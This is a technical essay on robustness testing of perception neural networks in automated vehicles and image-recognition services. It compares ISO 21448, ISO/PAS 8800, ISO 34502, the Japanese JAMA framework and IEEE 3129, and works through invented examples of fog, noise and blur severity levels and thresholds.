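Driving until every dangerous condition has occurred is impractical. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of automated driving at a 95% confidence level would take about 11 billion miles of driving. If the developer modified the system, they would have to start similar driving again.

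### Three standards for one collision

If a car with an automated motorway function hits a stationary car in fog because its camera's electronics failed, the collision falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. If everything worked as designed but the camera could not make out the stationary car, ISO 21448 applies. This standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in what the system was designed to do.

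*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and is for use with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates battery charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A camera network also needs ISO 21448, which is the source of most of its perturbation tests.

### From the operational design domain to a test case

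*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how a developer derives test scenarios under ISO 21448. The developer first defines the operational design domain, which for the motorway function might be speeds up to 80 km/h and visibility of at least 50 m. The developer then looks for triggering conditions, which are scenario conditions that expose a weakness in the system. A test scenario combines a triggering condition with a driving situation.

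*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes the missed object in a triggering condition, along with contributing factors such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. A grey car in fog on grey asphalt would therefore qualify, but fog alone would be incomplete. A tester who adds the same fog to photographs of red vans could get a good result without testing the dangerous case.

The test case for the motorway function might read:

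*Fog with 100 m visibility, a grey stationary car in the same lane, approach at 80 km/h. The vehicle must stop before it reaches the car.*

This includes a perturbation family (fog) and a severity level (100 m), but the pass criterion applies to the vehicle, not to the network's accuracy.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes tests with and without a suspected triggering condition. If the results are worse with the condition, the tester has confirmed the suspicion. This comparison again measures a performance drop, but in a driving function instead of on a set of labels. The tester can then look for the strength at which the condition begins to affect the results. The paper uses "threshold" for this severity level, not for a pass mark.

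A tester can also run the test without altering the image. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* proposes injecting perception weaknesses into the test, some general and some specific to a type of sensor. For the motorway function, the tester could delete the stationary car from the list of detected objects for one second and check whether the vehicle still stops in time. This would show how long a detection can be missing before the vehicle fails to stop in time, but not how often fog causes missed detections.

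Finding the triggering conditions is the hard part. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 has a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors and no concrete method for identifying new conditions. They propose a method that combines a statistical model of a scene with hypothesis tests. Experts examine the scenes, name possible triggering conditions, and add them to the model for another test, so the result still depends on what the experts notice.

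ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A planned perturbation test uses a known scenario. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that an earlier version of the standard listed example aspects for testing perception but did not specify how to carry out the tests.

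Some triggering conditions can be addressed without making the network more robust. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) gives the example of a camera whose detection gets worse in rain, where the remedy is to activate another sensor so that the system does not rely on the camera alone. A perturbation test of the camera network would show the same drop after that change, and only a test of the whole system could show whether the remedy works.

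### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the network

The analysis under ISO 21448 leads to a demand on the vehicle, which somebody has to turn into a demand on the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 recommends as a basis:

- functional requirements and the safety requirements allocated to the AI system
- the definition of the input space
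- AI safety properties, of which robustness is the relevant one here
- safety analyses of the AI system
- functional weaknesses that come to light during operation

For the motorway function, the resulting requirement could be that the network detects a stationary car 60 m away in at least 95% of approaches when fog limits visibility to 100 m. The fog condition comes from the input space and the 60 m from the vehicle's stopping distance, but the 95% has to come from a decision about acceptable risk.

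*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which do the driving under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over. I find the criticism convincing, because a developer could follow the whole procedure and still have no better reason to choose 95% than 90%.

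ISO/PAS 8800 also affects the test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses completeness and independence, two of the dataset properties in the standard, and recommends tracing every data requirement back to an AI safety requirement. A complete dataset for the motorway function would include the densest fog in the operational design domain and cars with little contrast to the road. Independence would mean keeping each foggy drive entirely in either the training data or the test data. Traceability helps an assessor find fog images that have no safety requirement behind them and may be unnecessary, as well as fog requirements that lack evidence because there are no fog images.

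A car maker can use general AI standards to measure robustness. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 under robustness, as IT and AI documents rather than automotive ones. The hazard analysis would determine which perturbations to test, and the ISO/IEC metrics would help measure their effect.

### Safety targets for the whole vehicle

ISO 34502, a standard on test scenarios for automated driving on limited-access highways, describes two typical forms of target for the vehicle (ISO, 2022). One is a limit on how often something happens, such as perception passing wrongly perceived objects to the vehicle's control less than once in *y* hours of operation. The other is a comparison with a reference, such as preventing every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

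The standard does not specify *y*. The targets come from general principles, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and from applicable regulations. A developer that claims conformity must meet every requirement or give a rationale showing that it still achieves the objectives. As with the BSI and Fraunhofer catalogues, much then depends on whether an assessor accepts the rationale.

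ISO 34502 refers to ISO/TR 4804 for overall guidance that combines SOTIF, functional safety and security. ISO/TS 5083 has since succeeded that report, so a new plan should cite ISO/TS 5083 instead. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A fog test could be part of that evidence, but the developer has to argue that fog with 100 m visibility was severe enough. Anyone claiming to follow ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600 should check its clauses on sensors for further conditions to test.

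### Deriving disturbances from sensor physics

Under both ISO 34502 and the Japanese framework, testers can find perturbations by asking which physical effects could prevent a sensor from working, without relying on past accidents. In ISO 34502, this approach and the perception scenarios are in informative annexes, so they are not requirements.

The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not the limits of the machine-learning algorithm that classifies detected objects. ISO assigns those to a separate analysis of the system. Different vehicles can therefore share the same scenarios, but these may not cover a weakness peculiar to one neural network, such as confusing white lorries with a bright sky.

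Security specialists from another team need to identify the relevant attacks. The scenario-based and system-based analyses then evaluate whether the vehicle is robust against them. ISO 34502 excludes cybersecurity, but it mentions stickers on traffic signs as an attack.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association develops this approach in much more detail for automated driving at Level 3 and above. It sorts the causes of perception disturbances by whether they lie in the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, or the object to be recognised. For radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, it then lists the physical mechanisms by which each cause interferes with perception. The result is a matrix with causes as rows and mechanisms as columns.

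The matrix reduces the number of tests because causes in the same column are interchangeable. For example, an even layer of water, snow, ice, dirt or car wax on a radar sensor weakens the signal. A tester could use water for all of them, because a wet film is easy to reproduce. The chosen cause must cover the operational design domain and be at least as severe as what the vehicle will encounter there. If wet snow can halve the signal, a film of water that removes only a fifth of it is too weak.

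This is a stronger justification for a severity level than most of the documents on AI in general require. It also takes more work, because someone has to measure how much of the signal the snow removes.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases the ranges of perception disturbances on legal limits, such as the closure of a road when visibility falls below 50 m, and on statistics for conditions such as rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun. Its earlier *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* defines the statistical range as what is possible "at certain probability" but does not specify the probability.

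The framework contains parameter ranges, but not all of them are final numbers. For rain on lidar, the ranges are based on drop sizes and fall speeds that a research institute measured in rainfall of 50 mm/h. In an annex on simulation, the range for a misaligned radar goes up to "±X" degrees, where X is the smallest angle that the vehicle's own check can detect. This rule suits a part that differs between vehicles. The association says the values in the simulation annex are not definitive.

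### Fog measured in metres

For cameras, the framework includes a formula that turns fog into a perturbation with a physical unit. It gives the share of contrast that remains when an object is at distance *d*:

C = e^(−σd)

Here σ describes how strongly the air weakens light. It is unrelated to the σ of the noise tests. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, σ = 2.996 / V.

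The motorway function needs to detect a stationary car early enough to stop. At 80 km/h, the vehicle travels about 11 m during a half-second delay and about 49 m while braking at 5 m/s², so the network has to detect the stationary car at about 60 m. At that distance, 17% of the contrast remains when visibility is 100 m, and about 3% when it is 50 m.

To apply this to a stored image, the tester mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog:

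L = L₀ × C + L_f × (1 − C)

L₀ is the original brightness of the object and L_f is the brightness of the fog. If a car and the road behind it differ by 50 brightness steps in clear air, they differ by only about 8 steps at 60 m in fog with 100 m visibility. The calculation requires the distance of every pixel and assumes that pixel values are proportional to the light. It also leaves out blur. The association found no explicit equation for the blur that fog, rain or snow causes, so a developer would have to measure it or choose a value.

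The frequency of fog can now help bound the severity. Suppose weather stations along the motorways record how often each level of visibility occurs, and the developer's fleet drives 10 million hours a year. Suppose also that a vehicle meets a stationary car in its lane once every 2,000 hours. A miss means the network has not detected the car at 60 m.

| Visibility | Share of driving time | Contrast left at 60 m | Stationary cars met per year | Miss rate | Misses per year |
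|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 m | 0.1% | 3–17% | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 100–200 m | 0.4% | 17–41% | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 200–500 m | 1% | 41–70% | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Over 500 m | 98.5% | Over 70% | 4,925 | 0.1% | 5 |

About half of the misses occur in 1.5% of the driving time. The table omits fog with visibility below 50 m because the road is closed in those conditions.

The developer could deal with the densest fog by excluding visibility below 100 m from the operational design domain, which would remove 2 of the 10 misses. The Japanese framework then requires the vehicle to detect that it is leaving its domain and to have a fallback strategy, so the developer would need evidence that the vehicle can recognise fog this dense.

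It could also have the vehicle slow down. At 40 km/h, the stopping distance falls to about 18 m, and 34% of the contrast remains at that distance even with 50 m visibility. Slowing down makes the network's task easier without making the network more robust. This is a good reason for the association's rule that the test should evaluate the whole system, including sensor fusion and later processing, rather than a single sensor. The vehicle has to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful driver, who would also slow down in fog.

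### Rain and low sun

Rain is harder to reduce to one number. In lidar sensing, raindrops weaken the light returning from a car and also reflect light back to the sensor, which can produce false points in front of the car. In the association's formulas, both signals fall with the square of the distance. Ignoring absorption and scattering along the way, drops at 5 m return as much light as a car at 100 m if they reflect 1/400 as strongly, because (100/5)² = 400.

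How strongly raindrops reflect depends on their size and fall speed as well as on the rainfall rate in mm/h, so a severity level of "50 mm/h" is incomplete. A sprinkler producing 50 mm/h of fine drops may disturb a lidar differently from natural rain of the same intensity.

For this reason, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines whether simulated rain is credible. It reports that the rain system at the CARISSMA test field can produce up to about 104 mm/h, twice the intensity in the Japanese lidar data. Such intensity is useful only if the drops resemble real raindrops. The paper also notes that radar is generally more robust to rain than cameras and lidar, so a test that applies rain only to the radar would probably overstate the robustness of a vehicle that depends on its camera.

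Low sun has a better-defined frequency, since the sun's position can be calculated for a given road, date and time. The camera's response is harder to reproduce. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the exposure control adjusts to the average brightness of the previous frame. Strong light or a sudden change in brightness can still leave white areas without detail. Brightening single photographs on a computer omits this adjustment and may produce images that the camera would never have taken. A video of the vehicle leaving a tunnel towards the sun would be a better test.

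### The judgements that remain

Physical units do not determine which conditions are reasonably foreseeable. One vehicle in the fleet drives 200 hours a year, about 12 minutes (0.1%) of them in visibility of 50–100 m. Such fog is rare for the vehicle's owner, but the whole fleet spends 10,000 hours a year in it. A developer that ignored conditions making up 0.1% or less of driving time would test only down to 100 m, whereas one that used the legal limit would test down to 50 m. The plan should state the cut-off and whether it applies to one vehicle or to the fleet.

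A developer also has to decide how finely to divide the range. If it tests the band from 50 to 100 m visibility only at 100 m, the obstacle has six times as much contrast as it would at 50 m. Test levels should be closer together in dense fog rather than equally spaced in visibility. For an obstacle 60 m away, contrast levels of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% correspond to visibility of about 196, 112, 78 and 60 m.

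An obstacle's colour can make it much harder to detect in the same fog. To represent the worst case, the association gives objects the same colours as the background, such as grey on asphalt or white on snow. Combined with the rarest fog, this tests conditions that few vehicles will ever meet. A developer can defend the test as a safety margin, but should not multiply the resulting miss rate by the frequency of fog, because that would assume every obstacle matches its background.

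The association acknowledges that rain, fog and similar obstacles can occur together, but treats them as mutually exclusive to keep the evaluation systematic. A plan that does the same would not meet the ISO/IEC draft's requirement on combinations.

How much residual risk to accept is the least technical of these choices. Suppose the developer accepts one miss in 500,000 hours. The fleet has 10 misses in 10 million hours, which is half the accepted rate. In visibility of 50–100 m, however, it has 2 misses in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the accepted rate. The function passes if the limit applies to the year as a whole and fails if it applies to each kind of weather. ISO 34502 does not prescribe either reading.

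### BSI's work on auditing AI in vehicles

An outside auditor needs criteria for judging such choices. BSI and ZF, a German car parts supplier, worked together on such criteria for a year. The result, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), was meant to provide generic requirements for AI in vehicles, along with test methods and tools. According to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security, the partners compiled 50 technical requirements, built an expandable test environment and tried the tests in simulation on selected use cases.

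Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues wrote in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023) that neither ISO 26262 nor UNECE R 155, the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, considered aspects specific to AI. The project responded to this gap, which ISO/PAS 8800 has since partly filled for safety.

A simulation can show that a test is feasible, but it gives an auditor only limited evidence about a real camera. The Japanese simulation annex therefore compares simulated sensors with real ones. For example, the number of points that a lidar under disturbance receives from an object may differ by up to 20% between the two. An auditor who accepts a simulated fog test should ask for such a comparison before looking at the miss rate.

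BSI and ZF planned a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations. Requirements that apply to many vehicle functions can hardly specify a value such as 100 m visibility, because the right value depends on speed, braking and the route. Such requirements could instead oblige the developer to show how it calculated the value. An auditor could check the calculation for the motorway function in a few minutes.

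## Which choices each document fixes and which it leaves open

An auditor has less to check when many choices are left open than when there is a calculated value. The table compares the documents on eight decisions. It also includes the *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (IEEE 3129, 2023) from IEEE, an international engineering association. This standard has a much narrower scope than the other documents, covering image recognition services that customers reach through a programming interface.

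The labels in the table have these meanings:

- "Fixed" means that the document makes the choice.
- "Justify" means that the provider chooses and has to give reasons.
- "Examples" means that the document lists possibilities but requires none of them.
- "Silent" means that the document has no rule on the decision.
- "Not stated" means that published descriptions of the document mention no rule, so a provider should check the full text.

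| Decision | ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 | DIN SPEC 92001-2 | BSI AIC4 | Fraunhofer catalogue | Road vehicles | IEEE 3129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Justify, with examples | Justify, from a threat model | Not stated, but disclose | Justify, with examples | Justify, with examples | Examples; parties agree |
| Severity range | Justify | Not stated | Not stated, but disclose | Justify | Partly fixed (Japan) | Silent; parties agree |
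| Spacing of levels | Justify | Not stated | Not stated | Examples | Not stated | Silent; parties agree |
| Combinations | Required, but which ones is open | Not stated | Not stated | Silent | Fixed: none (Japan) | Fixed: none |
| Sample size | Justify | Not stated | Not stated | Justify | Not stated | Recommended: at least 10,000 images |
| Metric | Fixed list | Not stated | Not stated, but disclose | Justify, with a list | Examples | Recommended formulas |
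| Threshold | Justify | Not stated | Not stated | Justify | Justify | Silent |
| Timing of the threshold | Fixed: before the assessment | Fixed order: criteria first | Not stated | Fixed order: criteria first | Not stated | Silent |

The column for road vehicles combines ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and the Japanese framework. "Japan" marks entries that come from the Japanese framework alone.

### The most open decisions

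The documents give the least guidance on spacing. None sets the distance between severity levels, and ISO/IEC mention a series of levels only in an example where a tester injects random noise "with increasing magnitude". The cap network loses 3 points at σ = 10 and 12 points at σ = 20. A factory whose cameras produce noise of σ = 14 cannot tell from these results whether the network stays within the 5-point threshold. The loss might stay near 3 points until σ = 18, or it might jump at σ = 11. Testing an extra level at σ = 14 would show whether the network stays within the threshold there, but none of the documents explicitly requires or recommends one.

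The documents give more guidance on perturbation families than on severities, although none prescribes a complete list of either. Four of the six columns include examples of families. Only the Japanese framework gives ranges for severity, and some of those are provisional. The Fraunhofer catalogue gives two example scales without values. A cap provider can therefore find sensor noise on several lists but has to work out how much noise to add.

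*Lost in Vagueness* separates "robustness of what" (the performance that should stay stable) from "robustness to what" (the perturbations). The documents give far more help with the first, through their guidance on metrics. For performance-drop tests, ISO/IEC require metrics that suit the task, as described in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213. For language tasks, the draft refers to a document that was still a work item. The contents list that DIN publishes for Part 1 of the series includes precision-recall curves and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

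Three columns fix when the provider sets its threshold or criteria, but none gives a number for the threshold.

The provider makes most of the choices in every column except IEEE 3129. An assessor can accept or reject the provider's reasons afterwards, but no document lets the assessor pick the severity level in advance.

IEEE 3129 requires the test requester and the tester to agree on the corruptions, attacks and severities. The requester can be a customer or the provider, and the tester can be either of these or an independent laboratory. If a customer commissions a laboratory, those two choose the noise levels, although the laboratory usually needs the provider's permission to test. If the provider takes both roles, it makes these choices alone.

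### What an assessor can reject

When the provider **has to justify a choice**, the assessor can reject the plan if it gives no reason, or if the reason does not lead to the chosen value or conflicts with the provider's own records. Suppose the cap provider limits its test to σ = 10 because of measurements of the factory's cameras. The assessor asks for the measurements and finds the one camera with σ = 20. By its own reasoning, the provider should then test up to σ = 20, unless it can explain why that camera does not count. However, the assessor cannot reject σ = 10 merely because another provider tested up to σ = 25.

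The ISO/IEC draft gives the assessor more grounds for judging a threshold, because it lists what thresholds must be based on. The list does not include the cost of retraining the network, so the assessor could reject a threshold of 15 points chosen because of that cost.

When a document guides a choice only by examples, the provider can ignore them without breaking a rule, so the assessor needs another basis for an objection. For images, ISO/IEC mention changes in lighting and weather. If the cap provider tests neither, the assessor can turn to the provider's description of the domain. That description includes lamps that dim with age, so a plan without dim light has a gap, but the provider can leave out snow because the description doesn't include it.

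If a document requires the provider to justify its choice, the provider has to show that the choice is right, but if the document only lists examples, it is up to the assessor to show that an omission is wrong.

Where a document is silent on a choice, the assessor has no rule to cite. IEEE requires a service to "demonstrate the ability to maintain its performance" under corruptions and attacks but sets no pass mark. For example, a service whose accuracy falls from 97% to 40% under blur could still submit a report that contains everything the standard requires. The assessor can check that the report includes the 40% figure, but a customer that wants a minimum accuracy has to put one in the contract.

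ISO/IEC give no sample size, but they require the provider to justify its dataset design choices, including the number of photographs and, if the dataset has several noise levels, the spacing between them. The Fraunhofer catalogue has a similar rule for test data. Neither document supports the claim that 200 photographs are too few, so an assessor who objects to a test of that size should cite the relevant rule and ask the provider to justify the number.

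AIC4's duty to disclose is weaker than a duty to justify. The auditor can object if the report omits a known 12-point drop at σ = 20, but has no stated pass mark for rejecting the drop once the provider discloses it.

### What IEEE 3129 specifies

IEEE published the standard in June 2023 and lists it as active. Its working group included Alibaba, Microsoft and several Chinese universities and research institutes. The tester needs only black-box access, so the standard would suit the cap service in the cloud.

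IEEE requires every evaluation to cover both corruptions and adversarial attacks, while the ISO/IEC draft leaves unclear whether both are required. IEEE lists five groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather, digital changes such as compression, and masks that hide part of the image. It adds style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph as a sketch or an oil painting.

An annex describes the corruptions and 28 attacks. Twelve are transfer attacks, in which the tester alters an image until it fools a substitute network and then sends it to the real service. The other 16 are query attacks, in which the tester keeps adjusting an image based on the service's answers. IEEE writes that testers "should" try these attacks, but the annex is only informative. Under the main text, the requester and tester decide which to use, so an assessor cannot reject a plan just because it includes only three of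 the 28.

Copying IEEE's examples can also produce a poor test. A second annex gives a sample evaluation with 12 query attacks. Many query attacks need the service's confidence scores, but the cap service returns only "sound" or "cracked". Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack work with labels alone, and the sample omits both, so a provider who copied it would miss some of the attacks best suited to the cap service.

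Before the test, the parties also set the severity levels, the maximum size of an adversarial perturbation, and the maximum number of queries. The report must list the settings, the source of the images, the steps of each test, and the results.

If a service returns several labels with confidence scores, the parties can agree to count a prediction as correct when the right label is among the K labels with the highest scores. If the cap service returned both of its labels with scores and the parties chose K = 2, every prediction would count as correct, however strong the noise.

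### How IEEE 3129 scores a service

The tester applies each of N corruptions to the same M photographs. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the service labels photograph i correctly under corruption j, and 0 if it does not. IEEE recommends these scores:

accuracy under corruption j: Rⱼ = (r₁ⱼ + r₂ⱼ + … + r_Mⱼ) / M

average robustness = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

worst-case robustness = share of photographs with rᵢⱼ = 1 for every j

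Suppose the cap service labels 90% of photographs correctly under noise, 84% in dim light, 76% when the image is out of focus and 70% under motion blur (invented figures). The average is 80%. The worst-case score, which counts only photographs labelled correctly under all four corruptions, could be anywhere from 20%, if no photograph fails more than once, to 70%, if every photograph that fails under another corruption also fails under motion blur.

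A provider can raise the average without improving the network. If the parties add four mild corruptions with 96% accuracy each, the average rises from 80% to 88%. Adding corruptions cannot raise the worst-case score, so a customer should ask for both scores and for the result under each corruption.

The average also gives every corruption equal weight, however often it occurs. IEEE's formulas have no term for severity, so the parties have to decide whether noise at σ = 5 and at σ = 20 counts as one corruption or two. If they count each level separately, the earlier drops of 1, 3 and 12 points average 5.3 points. Weighted by how often each level occurs, the drop is only 1.95 points at the first factory, which has mostly good cameras, and 7.1 points at the second. With a threshold of 5 points, the network would fail on the equally weighted average even though it is good enough for the first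 factory. That average would also understate the loss at the second.

### What the narrow scope gains and loses

The IEEE standard covers only image recognition, so it can be more definite about sample size and scoring than the general documents. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evaluations are hard to compare because they differ in their input changes, severity, datasets, metrics and acceptance criteria. Common formulas remove the difference in metrics. Results for two services are still comparable only if the tester uses the same images and settings for both, which a reader can check in the required report.

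The recommended minimum of 10,000 clean images also makes the results more precise. At an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 for the cap provider's 2,000 photographs. Results for rare classes are less precise. If 5% of the 10,000 images show cracked caps, the detection rate for cracks is based on only 500 images, and a rate of 90% has an interval of about ±2.6 points.

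IEEE's sample evaluation has 16 corruptions besides style transfer. Testing each at five severity levels on 10,000 photographs would require 800,000 uploads, which would take 80 days for a customer limited to 10,000 uploads a day. One query-based attack with up to 1,000 queries per photograph could take 1,000 days, so the provider would have to lift the limit for the tester.

The IEEE standard also loses some realism because testers generate every corrupted image with an algorithm, on the grounds that real disturbances are hard to control. The annex renders fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which creates random cloud-like patterns. Unlike the Japanese formula for fog, the severity levels for these patterns do not indicate visibility in metres.

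The listed corruptions cannot reproduce every kind of change. *Lost in Vagueness* describes a network for detecting signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American images. Blurring images cannot simulate a different group of patients with other lung diseases.

IEEE also applies only one corruption to each image, to show how the service reacts to that corruption. A provider could measure performance with IEEE's formulas and subtract the result from the accuracy on clean images to get the accuracy drop for the ISO/IEC draft. The provider would still need a justified threshold and separate tests of meaningful combinations of corruptions, such as noise with blur.

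### Other fixed tests

IEEE 3168-2024, approved in March 2024, is the companion standard for language-processing services, from the same working group as the image-recognition standard. According to its abstract, it specifies test cases and defines metrics and how to calculate them (IEEE, 2024). The abstract does not mention how strong the perturbations should be. One typing error per message and one in every fifth word could count as the same test case, so a provider would need to check whether the full standard sets the rate.

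A research benchmark fixes more than IEEE 3129 does. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies every type of corruption at five severity levels, for a total of 75 distinct corruptions. IEEE cites this work for its own groups of corruptions but did not adopt the five levels. The benchmark sets the same families, severity range and spacing for everyone, so no provider can leave out the level at which its network fails. A cap provider that used it would still have to find out which of the five noise levels, if any, matches its cameras.

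## Choosing families, severities and thresholds

Suppose a supplier develops a neural network that reads traffic signs for a dashboard display. (The classifier and all its figures are invented.) The network receives a small picture of a sign cropped from the camera image and classifies it as one of 43 types. Its domain of use is German towns and country roads, by day and night, in dry weather, rain or fog, at up to 100 km/h, with the sign 10 to 40 m ahead. It correctly classifies 96% of unaltered pictures from this domain.

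The supplier lists the conditions that could disturb the image, selects perturbation families, bounds their severity, sets levels within the bound, chooses a metric, fixes a threshold and records its reasons. The order matters because a supplier that started from the levels its network can handle would use the other steps only to justify those levels.

### From conditions to families

A tester who starts from the effects in an image-editing library will miss whatever the library lacks. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept 954 of them. The checklist covers the light source, the air, the object and the camera. For the sign reader, a tester could use these headings to identify low sun, fog and rain, faded or dirty signs, and noise, blur or dirt at the camera. A car maker that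 works from triggering conditions would add the driving situation.

Hu and colleagues then went through 50 image transformations available in software. They judged 45 relevant to safety, dropped 14 whose strength cannot be varied continuously, and tested eight of the rest. Dropping the 14 made the experiment easier, but a condition without a natural scale can be just as dangerous. *RESBev*, a 2026 driving study with six cameras, creates a scale for camera failure by treating one, two and four failed cameras as three severity levels.

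The closest published list for the sign reader comes from Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They altered photographs of German traffic signs to show rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.

The supplier selects noise, motion blur and fog. It also needs a reason for each condition it leaves out. Wipers might be a reason to leave out dirt on the glass in front of the camera, but not stickers on signs. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested two sign classifiers that were 99.0% and 97.4% accurate on unaltered pictures. Both coped fairly well with noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness, but a single sticker caused far more failures. So did making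 some parts of a picture brighter and others darker, which is closer to real sunlight on a sign. A plan that lists only "brightness" therefore doesn't specify whether the test is the easier uniform change or the harder uneven one.

In the same study, one classifier withstood shifts in position for 94.7% of the pictures and changes in size for 93.0%, but both together for only 85.5%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combined figure would have been about 88%. Noise and blur are the obvious pair to test together for the sign reader, as for the cap sorter, because poor light causes both.

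### Bounding severity by field conditions

Severity bounds are best based on measurements of the conditions the system will encounter. Groß and colleagues had 1,307 series of photographs, each showing one sign as a car approached it, but no weather data. They combined historical data from the German weather service with road locations from OpenStreetMap, a public map, to generate 2.7 million realistic situations. They then drew situations at random and altered the test photographs to match, so dense haze should appear in the test about as often as the records suggest.

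They did this to estimate how far to trust a classifier's answers, and they set no pass mark. A supplier could still use the method to find both a bound and a weight for each severity. However, weather records describe the air, so a program has to convert them into changes to the image. If it makes the haze too thin, every fog result will be too good. A random draw also contains few extreme cases, so the supplier should test the bound separately.

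Measurements at the camera avoid the conversion. The supplier photographs a grey card at night and finds noise of about σ = 8 on most roads and σ = 18 at the highest amplification, on the scale from 0 to 255. For motion blur, it can calculate how far the sign moves across the picture during one exposure:

blur in pixels = f × X × v × t / Z²

Here f is the focal length in pixels, X the sideways distance to the sign, Z the distance ahead, v the speed and t the exposure time. With f = 1,500, X = 3 m, Z = 20 m and a speed of 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the blur is about 3 pixels for an exposure of 10 milliseconds and about 6 pixels for 20 milliseconds. The sign is 45 pixels wide at that distance. At 10 m, the blur is four times as long but the sign is only twice as wide, so the plan has to state the distance.

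Testers can use optical data to set severity levels for blur that comes from the lens rather than from motion. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) bases one of its blur tests on how five real lenses spread a point of light across the picture.

Published values are a weaker substitute. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models, treats σ = 10 as typical camera chip noise and σ = 70 as severe amplification in low light. Noise from the supplier's camera never gets near 70. The study also matches a fog scattering coefficient of 0.3 to about 500 m of visibility and 0.7 to about 100 m. Under the usual exponential formula, cutting visibility to a fifth would make the coefficient five times as large, but 0.7 is only 2.3 times 0.3. A supplier should find out how the study scaled its distances before copying these values.

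### Bounding severity by what people can recognise

Hu and colleagues propose a different bound. If a change to a picture doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the machine's. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. For each of eight transformations, they used 1,000 altered pictures and collected five answers per picture.

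The researchers needed a common scale to compare noise with blur or frost, so they subtracted an existing measure of image quality from 1. The measure estimates how much visual information survives a change. A change that nobody can see, or that improves the picture, scores 0. The bound is the point on this scale where people's accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. For noise, it was 0.91, so people still recognised cars in very poor pictures.

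This gives the supplier a defensible answer to the objection that a test is impossible. If drivers can read the sign in the altered picture, the task is possible. But the bound doesn't depend on what the camera produces. People might read speed limits at σ = 60, but a network that fails there has failed under more noise than the supplier's camera ever produces. Conversely, in very dense fog the camera may deliver pictures that nobody can read, and it is then sensible to require the system to detect this.

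The supplier can't reuse the published values either. Hu and colleagues state that the data hold only for one task, one kind of image and one class of transformations. Their bound for frost, for example, was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for the tiny, blurry pictures in CIFAR-10. Telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign is also harder than saying whether a picture contains a car, which a random guess gets right half the time. The eight transformations did not include fog. The supplier would have to run its own experiment with enough participants, because with only a few, a decline has to be large to be statistically significant, which moves the bound towards harsher tests.

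The study's pass rule allowed no loss of accuracy within the bound, and none of the 13 networks met it with 95% confidence. Yet one of them, ResNet50, lost only about 0.45 percentage points under noise. A supplier can adopt the severity bound without adopting this threshold.

### Borrowing the levels of ImageNet-C

A supplier could also borrow its levels from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark with five severity levels for every corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed these levels to stop researchers from shifting the test conditions and picking favourable results, as they explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

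For Gaussian noise, the five standard deviations are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Both *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) give these values. On a scale from 0 to 255, they are about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97.

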